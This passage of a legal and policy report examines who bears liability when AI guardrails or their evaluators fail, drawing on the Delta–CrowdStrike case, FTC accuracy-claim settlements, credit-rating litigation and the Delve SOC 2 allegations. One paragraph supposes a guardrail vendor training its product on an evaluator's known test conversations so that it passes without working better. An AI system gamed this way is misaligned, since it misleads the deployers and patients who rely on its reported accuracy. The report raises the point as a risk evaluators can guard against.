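The company could use such a warranty before any injury occurred, and the remedy could be a free repair, a refund or the right to cancel. These remedies cost the vendor far less than an injury claim, so it might accept them even if it refused to raise the cap. A small customer buying through a website may not get the chance to ask for such a warranty.

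### CrowdStrike and Delta Air Lines

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update for the Falcon sensor, the part of its security monitor that runs on customers' machines. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, and many could not restart properly. Falcon failed by disabling the computers it was supposed to protect, not by missing an attack.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, affecting 1.3 million passengers, and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia that October. Delta claimed more than $500 million in out-of-pocket losses, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, said the companies' 2022 contract would cap any damages "in the single-digit-millions of dollars", less than 2% of what Delta claimed. CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Delta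 was trying to get around the contract by presenting a breach of contract as other kinds of wrongdoing, NBC Philadelphia reported.

In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue much of its lawsuit against CrowdStrike, including a claim of gross negligence. Delta says CrowdStrike released the update without basic testing and sent it to all customers at once instead of in stages. In her ruling, quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, the judge relied on Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. She also noted that CrowdStrike's president had publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong".

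After this ruling, Delta still has to prove its allegations, including that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. A Georgia court can dismiss a complaint at this stage only if it is certain that no claim could succeed, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

The judge also allowed a claim of computer trespass, in which Delta says it had chosen not to receive automatic updates and CrowdStrike installed this one anyway. If Delta wins on this claim, other customers could use the same argument against vendors that change software on their machines without permission. The argument would be less useful against most guardrail vendors, which can update a tool on their own servers without accessing the customer's computers.

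Delta did less well with its other arguments. The judge rejected its fraud claim, at least for statements CrowdStrike made before the two companies signed their contract in June 2022. She was also not persuaded that Delta could avoid Georgia's economic loss rule, which generally prevents a party to a contract from using negligence law to recover purely financial losses. Delta had already withdrawn claims under product liability and consumer protection law. Transportation Today took the ruling to suggest that the contract would cap any damages.

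The companies also disagree about how much of the loss CrowdStrike caused. The same update hit United Airlines, which was fully back online by the morning of July 22, according to an insurer's court filing described in *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (Romero, 2026). Delta took longer, which CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame on its outdated systems and its refusal of help. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that the airline depended more on Windows than its competitors did and that CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice (Fortune, 2024). If the case goes to trial, the court may have to distinguish between the disruption any airline would have suffered and Delta's additional days of disruption.

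As in the bank cases, a regulator investigated the customer. The US Department of Transportation looked into why Delta recovered so slowly and how it treated passengers, and closed its investigation in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike was still in discovery, the stage at which each side obtains evidence from the other, when CrowdStrike published its report for the quarter to April 2026. Passengers had also sued CrowdStrike, but a federal court dismissed their case in June 2025. According to CrowdStrike (2025), the court dismissed it because US airline law overrides state-law claims about airline services, even when passengers sue a supplier instead of the airline. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026.

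The outage has still cost CrowdStrike about $178 million after insurance in the two financial years to January 2026, and another $18 million in the following quarter, according to the figures in its *Commitments and Contingencies*. These costs include fees for lawyers and other professional services. CrowdStrike has also offered settlements to some customers, but it describes the total as immaterial and expects its insurers to cover all of it. Much of the money therefore appears to have gone to handling the aftermath, and little to compensating customers.

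### When a cap does not protect the vendor

Courts in many places will not enforce a liability cap if the party it protects committed fraud or was grossly negligent. Gross negligence is much worse than an ordinary mistake. In Georgia, it means failing to take even slight care.

New York's highest court applied this principle to a monitoring company in *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp.* (1992). The company watched fire alarms for a Manhattan skyscraper, but a dispatcher who had misunderstood a phone call ignored the building's signals during a fire. The court held that the contract's limit on liability would not protect the company if a jury found gross negligence, which the court described as conduct close to intentional wrongdoing or showing reckless indifference to others' rights.

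A guardrail that catches 95% of emergencies instead of 98% does not come close to meeting this standard. A vendor that released a new version of a medical guardrail without testing it on a single emergency might meet it. If the vendor's own tests showed 95% but it kept advertising 98%, a customer could allege fraud. The customer would usually need the vendor's internal records to prove either claim, so surviving a motion to dismiss is very important. The customer can then seek those records in discovery, which also gives the vendor a reason to settle.

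A contract can still defeat a fraud claim based on advertising. Under Delaware law, a business that states in a contract that it did not rely on statements outside the contract usually can't sue over them, even if they were lies. A clause that only supersedes earlier statements, like the one in AWS's agreement, is less likely to block a claim.

European law can be more favorable to customers who buy on standard terms. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in a vendor's standard terms. In Germany, a business can't use standard terms to limit its liability for gross negligence. Even if it breaches an essential duty through ordinary negligence, the cap must cover the foreseeable loss typical of that kind of contract. Injury after a missed emergency is a typical and foreseeable result of a faulty medical guardrail, so the telehealth company would have a good argument that a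 €60,000 cap in standard terms was invalid under German law. Its argument would be weaker if the two companies had negotiated the cap individually.

### Public action over false accuracy claims

Deceptive advertising can be illegal even if the contract prevents a customer from suing over it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has acted against three companies for overstating what their detection or recognition tools could do. The Texas attorney general reached a similar settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose AI software summarises hospital patients' records.

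| Company and tool | Claim | Evidence against it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv, weapons scanners (FTC, 2024) | The scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items | They missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a school stabbing | No unsupported claims; some schools could cancel their contracts |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition (FTC, 2024) | The software has no racial or gender bias, and the company trained it on millions of faces | The training images showed about 100,000 people, and error rates in government tests varied between groups | No claims about accuracy or bias without reliable testing |
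| Workado, detection of AI-written text (FTC, 2025) | 98% accurate | 53% accurate on general text in independent testing | No unsupported claims; notice to customers |
| Pieces Technologies, medical summaries (Texas, 2024) | Fewer than one severe invented statement per 100,000 | State investigators concluded that the error rates were probably inaccurate | Explain how it calculates such rates; warn customers of harmful uses |

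None of the four settlements required the company to compensate customers or anyone harmed by a mistake. The schools that could cancel their contracts with Evolv came closest to compensation, because they could stop paying for scanners they no longer trusted.

Workado's case is the most similar to the telehealth example. Workado advertised the same 98% figure, and the FTC alleged that it had trained or fine-tuned its model to classify only academic writing, though it sold the detector for all kinds of text. A guardrail vendor would be making a similar mistake if it measured its catch rate on clearer messages than real patients write. But the shortfall would be much smaller, and if the guardrail achieved 95%, a regulator would find it harder to prove that 98% was false.

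The final order against Workado, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates to August 28, 2025, requires the company to have reliable evidence before it makes a claim about effectiveness. It must also keep that evidence and report to the FTC on its compliance for four years. The company could face a penalty of up to $53,088 for any later violation. The standard of evidence for AI products is still unsettled, but Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the evidence will probably need to include information about how the company trained and tested the model.

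Workado did not admit wrongdoing, but it has to send its customers a letter that the FTC drafted. CyberScoop quotes a line from it: "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims." A deployer that received a letter like this about its guardrail would learn that the FTC considers the vendor's claims unproven, which its own logs could not show. It would also find it harder to tell a regulator that it had no reason to doubt the tool.

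The Evolv case shows why a vendor that advertises a catch rate should also give its false-alarm rate. After the stabbing, the school raised the scanners' sensitivity to find more knives, and according to the FTC about half of the alarms were then false. A guardrail vendor could raise its catch rate in the same way, but the nurse would then be sent far more harmless conversations.

Pieces denied wrongdoing, and its settlement did not establish a correct error rate. Hospitals gained a right to clearer explanations of the company's figures, but they still had to measure for themselves how often the summaries were wrong. Orders like these can stop a vendor from publishing a false number without requiring it to disclose its actual error rate. A cautious vendor may then advertise no miss rate at all, leaving buyers to ask for one and get it written into the contract.

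## Claims by people who relied on a rating they did not buy

A buyer that doubts a vendor's accuracy figure may look for an outside test. Often the vendor has paid for that test too, and the buyer has no contract with the evaluator. Investors have been in this position since the 1970s. They rely on credit rating agencies to grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, many of these grades proved far too generous. *The Credit Rating Crisis* reports more than 11,000 downgrades of securities that had held the top grade, AAA. Many investors sued the agencies, but most of the American lawsuits failed early.

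### Why borrowers pay for their own grades

Before 1970, investors paid for ratings by subscription. Moody's then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in 1974. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. After the change, an agency could lose a customer by giving its bonds a low rating.

Regulators had meanwhile made ratings hard to avoid. In 1936, US authorities barred banks from buying bonds classed as speculative in the rating manuals. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers needed, but accepted them only from agencies it recognised. At the end of 2000, it recognised only Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

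The agencies call each rating an opinion and tell readers not to treat it as advice to buy. This helps them in court, because an opinion about the future can be wrong without being careless, and US law gives opinions on public matters strong protection as free speech. So a pension fund that is allowed to buy only rated bonds could have no promise from anyone that the ratings were sound.

### The "regulatory license" argument

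In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the law professor Frank Partnoy argued that credit rating agencies were selling "regulatory licenses". A high rating permits a bank or fund to buy a bond, whether or not the rating is accurate, so an issuer would have a reason to pay for a rating that no investor believed. Defenders of the agencies had argued that reputation mattered more, because investors would ignore an agency that gave bad ratings and issuers would stop paying it. Partnoy responded that the agencies remained very profitable even though their ratings gave investors little information that bond prices had not already shown.

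Partnoy proposed taking ratings out of the rules and using market prices instead, such as the extra interest a bond pays over a safe one. The agencies would then have only their accuracy to sell. *Limits of Dodd-Frank’s Rating Agency Reform* (2013) suggests that the licence had another drawback, because agencies that did not have to compete on quality could get by with minimal competence.

Regulation explains only part of the demand for ratings. Many investors have internal policies that require a certain rating, and sellers of complex debt have promised one in their prospectuses. These private requirements would remain even if every regulator stopped using ratings. The argument is strongest where the law specifies a particular kind of verdict and only a few organisations may give it.

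### Whether payment changed the grades

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, which created a natural experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the grades that the two agencies gave to the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its grades rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's grades for the same bonds as well.

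The average rise was small, about a fifth of a rating category, and reduced a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. The rise appeared only where the conflict of interest was greater. In the published article, Jiang and colleagues (2012) treated the conflict as greater when a bond was likely to bring in a higher fee or had lower credit quality.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), a later study of the same period, gives a different interpretation of the rise. It found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors. A company that pays for its rating may also share more information with the agency. Both effects could be real, so the corporate bond evidence supports a modest bias at most.

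The evidence on structured debt is much worse for the agencies. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Losses reduce the lowest tranche first, so the top tranche can be safer than the average loan in the pool. A bigger AAA-rated tranche lets the seller raise more money cheaply.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, used data from one leading agency on 916 CDOs to compare the AAA tranche that the agency's own model supported with the one the agency approved. In a 2009 draft, they reported that the agency had enlarged the tranche in 84% of cases, by an average of 12.1 percentage points across the sample. The weakest deals gained the most. In the fifth of CDOs where the model supported the smallest AAA tranches, the average was 42.6% under the model and 69.4% as approved.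 In the fifth where the model supported the largest, about 85%, the agency changed almost nothing.

An experienced analyst may honestly adjust a model's result to account for something the model leaves out. But the CDOs with large adjustments suffered more severe downgrades than the others, which should not have happened if the agency had been correcting the model's mistakes. The agency also applied its own standard leniently. Until April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its default limit for AA, the next grade down. Allowing for both problems, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, near the bottom of what cautious investors will buy.

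These data come from a single agency and don't reveal anyone's motives. Competition is a likely cause. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that S&P and Moody's typically approved AAA tranches of identical size even when they disagreed about the risks, which suggests one relaxed its judgement to match the other. Tranches that both rated AAA were more likely to default than those rated by only one. But *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that, among CDOs backed by other structured securities, tranches with one rating were more likely to be downgraded up to January 2008, so a second rating did not clearly help or hurt.

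Making investors pay for ratings would not remove every bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that participants' ratings were biased by their investor clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

### What a relying party has to prove

Without a contract, a party that relied on a rating usually has to sue for fraud or negligence. Negligence is easier to prove, but courts are reluctant to award damages for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from personal injury or property damage.

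In the classic American case, accountants certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, in 1924 and gave the company 32 copies, knowing that it would show them to lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but the company was insolvent. An employee had added about $700,000 of invented sales to the accounts, and the accountants had not checked them. A lender the accountants had never been told about relied on a copy and lost its money. A jury awarded the lender about $187,000 for negligence.

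New York's highest court overturned the award. Chief Judge Cardozo (1931) warned in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* that a careless slip could otherwise make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted the accountants with a public weigher who had certified a load of beans and sent the buyer a copy. The buyer could sue the weigher because the certificate's whole purpose was to inform the buyer.

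The lender could still sue for fraud, which Cardozo defined broadly enough to include claiming knowledge one does not have. The accountants said they had checked a sample of about 200 invoices, but did not claim that it included any of the 17 fake ones. Cardozo thought sampling was probably adequate for ordinary entries but not for an entry that had no support in the company's other books. An AI evaluator would be open to a similar fraud claim if it certified a catch rate without running the tests, but not if it ran them honestly, even if badly.

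Many US states protect relying parties more than New York does. They follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. According to *Economic Harm*, a casebook chapter that reprints the section's main text, someone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business can be liable to a "limited group of persons". The supplier must intend the information for that group or know that the client will pass it on to them, and the loss must come from the kind of transaction the information was meant to influence. The supplier doesn't need to know their names. If a client tells its accountant it wants a $50,000 loan from some bank, the accountant owes a duty to whichever bank makes the loan. But if the client names one bank and then goes to another, the accountant owes no duty to the second.

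The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo already owned shares in a company, Fidelity, and bought the rest after reading Fidelity's audited accounts, which Caparo said had overstated the profits. The court held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care. An adviser owes such a duty only if it knows who will receive the advice and the specific purpose it will be used for. The law required the audit so that shareholders could supervise the company, not to help them decide whether to buy more shares.

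Suppose the guardrail vendor in the telehealth example hires an evaluator, which carelessly confirms the 98% catch rate in its report. The telehealth company buys the guardrail because of the report and later has to pay to replace it. Whether it could sue the evaluator for that cost would depend on what the evaluator knew when it wrote the report.

| What the evaluator knew | New York | Section 552 | England |
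|---|---|---|---|
| The telehealth company would use the report to decide on this purchase, and the evaluator dealt with it directly | Probably a duty | Duty | Probably a duty |
| The vendor would show the report to a shortlist of telehealth companies, which it did not name | Probably no duty | Probably a duty | Possibly a duty, if the shortlist is a clear enough group |
| The vendor might publish the report | No duty | Probably no duty | Probably no duty |

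Even if the evaluator owed it a duty, the company would have to show that it was reasonable to rely on the report and that no valid disclaimer protected the evaluator. The company could not easily create a duty by telling the evaluator that it was relying on the report. *Economic Harm* describes a lender that telephoned an auditor to say it was relying on an audit. New York's highest court ruled against the lender, reasoning that otherwise every lender would make the same call and get free insurance.

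A law that made evaluations compulsory could help or hurt relying parties. Under section 552, someone with a public duty to provide information can be liable to anyone the duty is meant to protect. Under *Caparo*, a court would ask why the law required the evaluation. If its only purpose was to inform a regulator, a customer who relied on it would probably lose. Legislators who want customers to be able to sue should therefore state this in the law.

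These limits concern financial loss. Injured patients have other claims, with different rules.

### American investors and the opinion defence

The credit rating agencies argued in US courts that their ratings were opinions on matters of public concern. People who sue over such opinions generally have to show "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

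The most important ruling against the free-speech defence was *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co* (2009). Shira Scheindlin, a federal trial judge in New York, held that ratings sent to "a select group of investors", rather than to the public at large, do not get the broadest free-speech protection, Insurance Journal (2009) reported. The investors had bought notes from a structured investment vehicle, a company that borrows for short periods to buy longer-term debt, which defaulted in October 2007. They alleged that the rating agencies had received a fee at the vehicle's launch and further payments based on its value, which gave the agencies a reason to help it grow.

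The ruling allowed the fraud claims to continue but did not decide them. In June 2010 Scheindlin refused to let the investors sue as a class, according to Davis Polk (2010), the law firm that represented Morgan Stanley. This left out many investors who had not sued in their own names. The remaining claimants settled in April 2013, just before trial, so no jury considered how the agencies had reached their ratings. Robbins Geller's *Plaintiffs Reach “Landmark” Settlement in Case Against Rating Agencies and Morgan Stanley*, published by the investors' lawyers, quotes a Reuters report that investors in more than three dozen other cases over mortgage-backed securities had failed to get past preliminary motions.

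California's public pension fund, CalPERS, succeeded in a similar way. In 2006 it put about $1.3 billion into three top-rated structured investment vehicles, and in 2009 it sued the agencies for negligent misrepresentation. The vehicles sold their debt only to large, qualified investors, which helped CalPERS argue that it belonged to a limited group that the agencies had meant to guide. A California appeals court let the claim go ahead in 2014. S&P settled for $125 million in 2015 and Moody's for $130 million in 2016, together about a fifth of the money invested. By contrast, a federal appeals court in 2012 rejected a negligence claim by Ohio pension funds over mortgage-backed securities, because the funds did not belong to any such group.

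The largest payments went to governments. S&P agreed in February 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to the US Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. In January 2017 Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million to the department, 21 states and the District. Neither company admitted breaking the law. The department used a statute that allows civil penalties for fraud affecting banks, so it did not have to show that the agencies owed investors a duty of care or that any particular investor had relied on a rating. As in the FTC's cases over advertised accuracy, a public authority could act where private claimants struggled, but the investors received little of the money.

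### Why the Australian councils won

Thirteen local councils in New South Wales took a rating agency to a full trial, which few American investors managed to do. The councils had bought about A$16 million of AAA-rated notes in 2006 and 2007 and got back less than 10% of their money. The notes were a highly leveraged bet on the price of insurance against companies' defaults. In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*, the trial judge accepted a description of them as "grotesquely complicated" (Jagot, 2012).

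The bank ABN Amro had created the notes and hired S&P to rate them. To earn a AAA rating, the notes had to default in fewer than 0.728% of simulated runs. ABN Amro knew roughly how S&P would run the simulation, so it worked out assumptions that would produce a pass and pressed S&P to use them. It told S&P in writing five times that the market's average volatility had been 15%, when it had been about 28%. S&P could easily have calculated the correct figure but did not, and at a realistic volatility the notes would not have earned AAA.

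The notes did badly when default insurance was cheap. S&P also conveniently assumed that a cheap period would last for one year. In its own modelling, the notes failed the AAA test if the period lasted for two. By the time S&P rated the series that the councils bought, it had recognised that the 15% figure was too low. It still rated the notes AAA without modelling them, because it treated them as a copy of an earlier series.

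Jagot found that no reasonably competent agency could have given this rating and that S&P had been negligent and misleading. She divided the councils' losses equally between S&P, ABN Amro and Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), the firm that had sold the councils the notes. LGFS had also lost nearly A$16 million on notes it kept, and S&P and ABN Amro each had to pay half of that. S&P's share, including a third of a related settlement, was about A$14 million before interest and costs.

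S&P lost its appeal in 2014. The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015) says that the case is believed to be the first in which a court entered judgment against a rating agency for negligence or misleading conduct. Clarke and Edwards (2014), in *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*, explain how the court dealt with S&P's objections:

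- S&P said that it could owe money to an indeterminate number of people. The court replied that S&P knew the size of the issue and the minimum purchase, so there could be no more than 80 investors.
- S&P said that the investors could have protected themselves. The court found that neither LGFS nor the councils could have checked or reproduced the rating.
- S&P said that it had no contract with the investors. The court thought this did not matter, because ABN Amro had hired S&P precisely so that it could show them the rating.

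The claims that got furthest in the US and Australia involved products sold to a restricted group. The Australian councils also benefited from laws against misleading conduct that do not require proof of fraud. S&P's internal records also helped them by showing in detail how it had reached the rating, and one of its senior analysts had called the ratings "analytical bs at its worst".

Other courts might not agree. Clarke and Edwards doubt that an English court would so readily excuse investors who had not tried to assess the risk, and suggest that investors who can't assess a product should hire an adviser or buy something else. CMS, in *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors*, expects claims to be much harder when the investor is sophisticated or the product is simpler. Most deployers could reasonably reply that they were unable to repeat a specialist evaluation.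 But a company that could have tested a guardrail on 1,000 invented emergencies, and did not, would look less vulnerable than a small council faced with these notes.

### The attempt to make agencies liable as experts

In 2010 the US Congress tried to make rating agencies easier to sue. Under the Securities Act of 1933, experts such as accountants can be liable to investors if they agree to be named in the offering documents for a public sale of securities and their part of those documents is misleading. Investors do not have to prove fraud, but an expert can escape liability by showing that it investigated reasonably and believed what it said. Since 1982 an SEC rule, 436(g), had exempted the recognised rating agencies from this liability.

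The Dodd-Frank Act, signed on July 21, 2010, abolished the exemption. An issuer now needed a rating agency's written consent to include its rating in offering documents, and an agency that consented accepted liability as an expert. The major agencies refused to consent, so issuers could not include their ratings in the documents, though the agencies could still publish them.

Another SEC rule required issuers of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of car loans, mortgages or similar debts, to disclose any rating that was a condition of the sale. Nearly all of these sales depended on a rating, so issuers had to include it in their offering documents. They could not lawfully do so without the rating agency's consent, which no agency would give, and public offerings of asset-backed securities stalled.

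On July 22, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that they would not recommend enforcement action if it omitted the ratings. This relief was due to last six months, but in November the staff extended it indefinitely. Congress's change remained law, but the agencies had no expert liability as long as issuers left ratings out of the documents.

The rating agencies' refusal was tested for only a day or so after the Dodd-Frank Act became law, and nobody learned whether they would have agreed in return for higher fees or a limit on damages. The episode therefore doesn't prove that evaluators will always refuse to work if the law makes them liable. It does show that liability is hard to impose on a few suppliers whose evaluations the rules require. The act also told federal agencies to remove ratings from their own rules, as Partnoy had recommended. If the SEC had first dropped its disclosure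 requirement, the rating agencies' refusal would have given them much less power over the market.

### The European rule

The EU created a right to sue rating agencies in 2013. According to Clarke and Edwards, investors and issuers can claim damages if an agency breaks the EU's rules on ratings intentionally or with gross negligence. The breach must have affected the rating, and an investor must also have reasonably relied on the rating. Claimants are expected to provide detailed evidence that the breach affected the rating, which is difficult without the agency's files.

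The European rule gives investors a claim without a contract or a special relationship with the agency, but they must prove more than ordinary carelessness. The Australian councils had to prove only negligence on their common-law claim. Investors do not appear to have used the European rule much. No award of damages under it has become well known, though agencies may have settled some claims privately. Because such a claim is so hard to prove, the rule probably puts less pressure on agencies than EU supervision does, since a public authority can inspect and fine them.

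### How far the comparison extends to AI evaluators

AI evaluations are paid for in much the same way as credit ratings. AI developers hired Irregular to test their models, and a guardrail vendor that wants an independent accuracy figure will usually have to pay for it. These customers can choose a different evaluator next time. No study has yet measured whether this makes AI evaluations more lenient, and evidence from corporate bonds suggests the effect can be small. It may be larger when a few customers provide most of the business and each product is hard for outsiders to judge, as with CDOs.

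AI vendors could also do what ABN Amro did. Griffin and Tang note that the banks that assembled CDOs had free access to the agencies' software and often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. A guardrail vendor that knew an evaluator's test conversations could train its product to recognise them and pass the test without performing any better with real patients. An evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping its test cases secret and by checking the vendor's claims itself, which S&P failed to do with the volatility figure.

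The comparison is weaker so far on mandatory use. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer decides what to do about an outside evaluator's verdict, so the verdict is not a licence to sell. A certificate from a notified body is closer to Partnoy's licence, because some products cannot go on sale without one. If future rules accepted a passing score from an approved evaluator as proof of compliance, vendors would have a reason to buy the score even if no customer trusted it.

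Thousands of investors may also rely on the same credit rating, whereas a private report on a guardrail might reach only a dozen potential customers. The fear of indeterminate liability is then much less convincing, and a deployer on a known shortlist would be in a position similar to the Australian councils'. An evaluator could reduce this exposure by publishing the report to everyone, because the readers would no longer be a limited group and, in the US, the evaluator would have a better free-speech defence. If courts follow these cases, evaluators would have a legal reason to publish, which is useful to the public, but most readers would be unable to sue for negligence.

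The greatest difference between rating agencies and AI evaluators is that the evaluators lack a long record of outcomes. Researchers could test the rating agencies because two of them had graded the same bonds on similar scales, and because defaults and downgrades are public. AI evaluators have no common scale, the systems they test may change within months, and nobody may ever count the emergencies that a guardrail missed. This makes bias harder to detect and negligence harder to prove. In the Australian case, the experts agreed that a competent agency had to model both normal and exceptional conditions, so the court had a standard for judging S&P. A court would find it harder to say what a reasonably competent AI evaluator should have done.

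Evaluators might also refuse to work under a strict liability rule, as the rating agencies did, but the effect could be less visible. The Code of Practice exempts developers from outside testing if they can't find a qualified evaluator, so they could keep releasing models, and there would be no stalled market to force a regulator to respond.

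## Claims against certifiers of security and product safety

Large companies often want an outside report on a software vendor's security before they sign a contract. In the US they usually ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines how the vendor protects its customers' data and runs its service. A guardrail vendor could get a clean report even if its product misses emergencies, because the examination does not normally measure a product's accuracy. But the market for these reports is older than the market for AI evaluations, and in 2026 a dispute arose over who is responsible for hundreds of reports that may be worthless.

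### What a SOC 2 report covers

The company under examination chooses its own security measures, called controls, often with an adviser's help. For example, a control might require deleting a customer's data when the contract ends. The company describes its systems and signs a statement that the description is accurate. A firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) then designs tests, examines the evidence and signs an opinion on whether the controls are suitable. For a Type II report, which is more demanding, the firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

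Only a CPA firm can give this opinion, under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, dozens of technology companies now sell software that gathers the evidence, and some refer their clients to CPA firms. The CPAs it quotes worry that promises of fast, cheap reports push accountants to skip necessary work. These CPAs compete with the high-volume firms they criticise, so they have an interest in saying this.

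A SOC 2 report is for a restricted group, mainly customers who know enough about the service to interpret it. As with credit ratings sent to a select group, the restriction could help a reader who sues over an auditor's careless opinion. Many companies also put a SOC 2 badge on a public web page, where visitors see the auditor's conclusion without the tests behind it.

A Type II report provides less assurance than the badge suggests. Jeff Brown, quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), says such a report was "never meant to be a security guarantee". It covers particular controls during a limited period, so its opinion can be correct even if the company is hacked the following month, or through a weakness that none of the controls addressed.

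### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a US startup founded in 2023, sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2 reports and similar certificates. In December 2025, a spreadsheet linking to hundreds of its clients' draft reports was publicly accessible. DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous customer who worked with people from other client companies, uses these files as the main evidence for the accusations in *Delve*. The central accusation is that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and sent them to audit firms that approved them without real checks.

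| Part of a SOC 2 report | Who normally supplies it | Who supplied it in Delve's drafts, as DeepDelver alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's opinion | The CPA firm | Delve's template |
| Signed statement by management | The company | The company |
| Description of systems and security | The company | Delve's template, with a few paragraphs and diagrams from the company |
| List of controls | The company, often with an adviser | Delve's template |
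| Tests and their results | The CPA firm | Delve's template |

Of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak, 493 contained the same sentence about security software, and 492 contained a sentence with the same grammatical mistake. Shared templates, which Delve openly provides, could explain this repetition.

The test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test four controls because the relevant event had not occurred. Every report stated, for example, that the client had made no significant changes to key staff and had lost no customers during the period. If each client independently had a 99% chance of making no such staff changes, the chance that all 259 made none would be 0.99^259, or about 7%. If each had a 95% chance, it would be less than one in 500,000.

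Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its systems. DeepDelver also says that the software offered ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that Delve marked security training as complete for some of the author's colleagues who had done none.

Outsiders can't check the identity of the accuser, a dissatisfied customer, but they can examine the leaked files. The files' main weakness as evidence is that they are drafts. DeepDelver says several audit firms signed the same template. To establish whether an auditor did any testing, an investigator would need the signed reports and the auditor's working papers.

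### Delve's reply

Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers in December that an AI-generated email had made false claims about the company. He said human error had exposed a document and that the customers' audit reports were still valid. After DeepDelver's article appeared in March, Delve denied faking evidence or signing audit reports. It said its software helps customers organise evidence, and that independent, licensed audit firms issue the audit opinions.

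In a video on April 3, the two founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" and called the reports a smear campaign, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. Kaushik said the anonymous posts combined fabricated claims with selective screenshots and data taken out of context.

Delve also offered customers a free audit by a different firm, a free penetration test (a simulated attack on their systems) and direct contact with their auditors. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a university site that summarised TechCrunch's reporting, reports that Delve removed substandard audit firms from its network and that Kaushik admitted it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. By then Delve had separated from Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed it. Delve has conceded that some of its service was poor, but not that anyone fabricated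 a report.

Delve's point about the auditors is correct, since a firm that signs an opinion is responsible for it even if a software company drafted every word. But the reply does not explain why a draft would contain test results before the auditor had anything to test. If the allegations are true, the audit firms would be accountable to their profession for signing, and Delve to its customers for what it sold them.

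### Customers who held the reports

The free audits are useful to customers that had real security measures but a doubtful report, while those that never had the measures have a larger problem. Summer Fowler, another expert quoted by IANS, warned that some of Delve's clients could face criminal liability under US health privacy law and fines of up to 4% of global revenue under the EU's data protection law. An invalid SOC 2 report would not breach either law by itself. A regulator would have to find that the company had failed to protect the data, and like the banks with faulty monitors, the company could not pass that duty to its supplier.

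Many of these customers would also struggle to present themselves as victims. DeepDelver admits that the author's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, then kept quiet when Delve's software gave the company's customers wrong answers about its security. The company lost several deals when buyers asked for proof. If it sued Delve for deceiving it, Delve could point out that the company had accepted minutes of meetings it knew had never happened.

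Buyers further down the chain would be more sympathetic claimants, because they saw only the finished report. They would still have to show that they relied on it and lost money as a result. A buyer that filed the report without reading it, which DeepDelver says many large companies do, would be unable to show reliance.

### Professional discipline and the search for a regulator

Other accountants check CPA firms through peer review, which takes place every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A reviewer who reads only one SOC 2 file may miss copied text, because it looks normal until someone compares it with another client's report.

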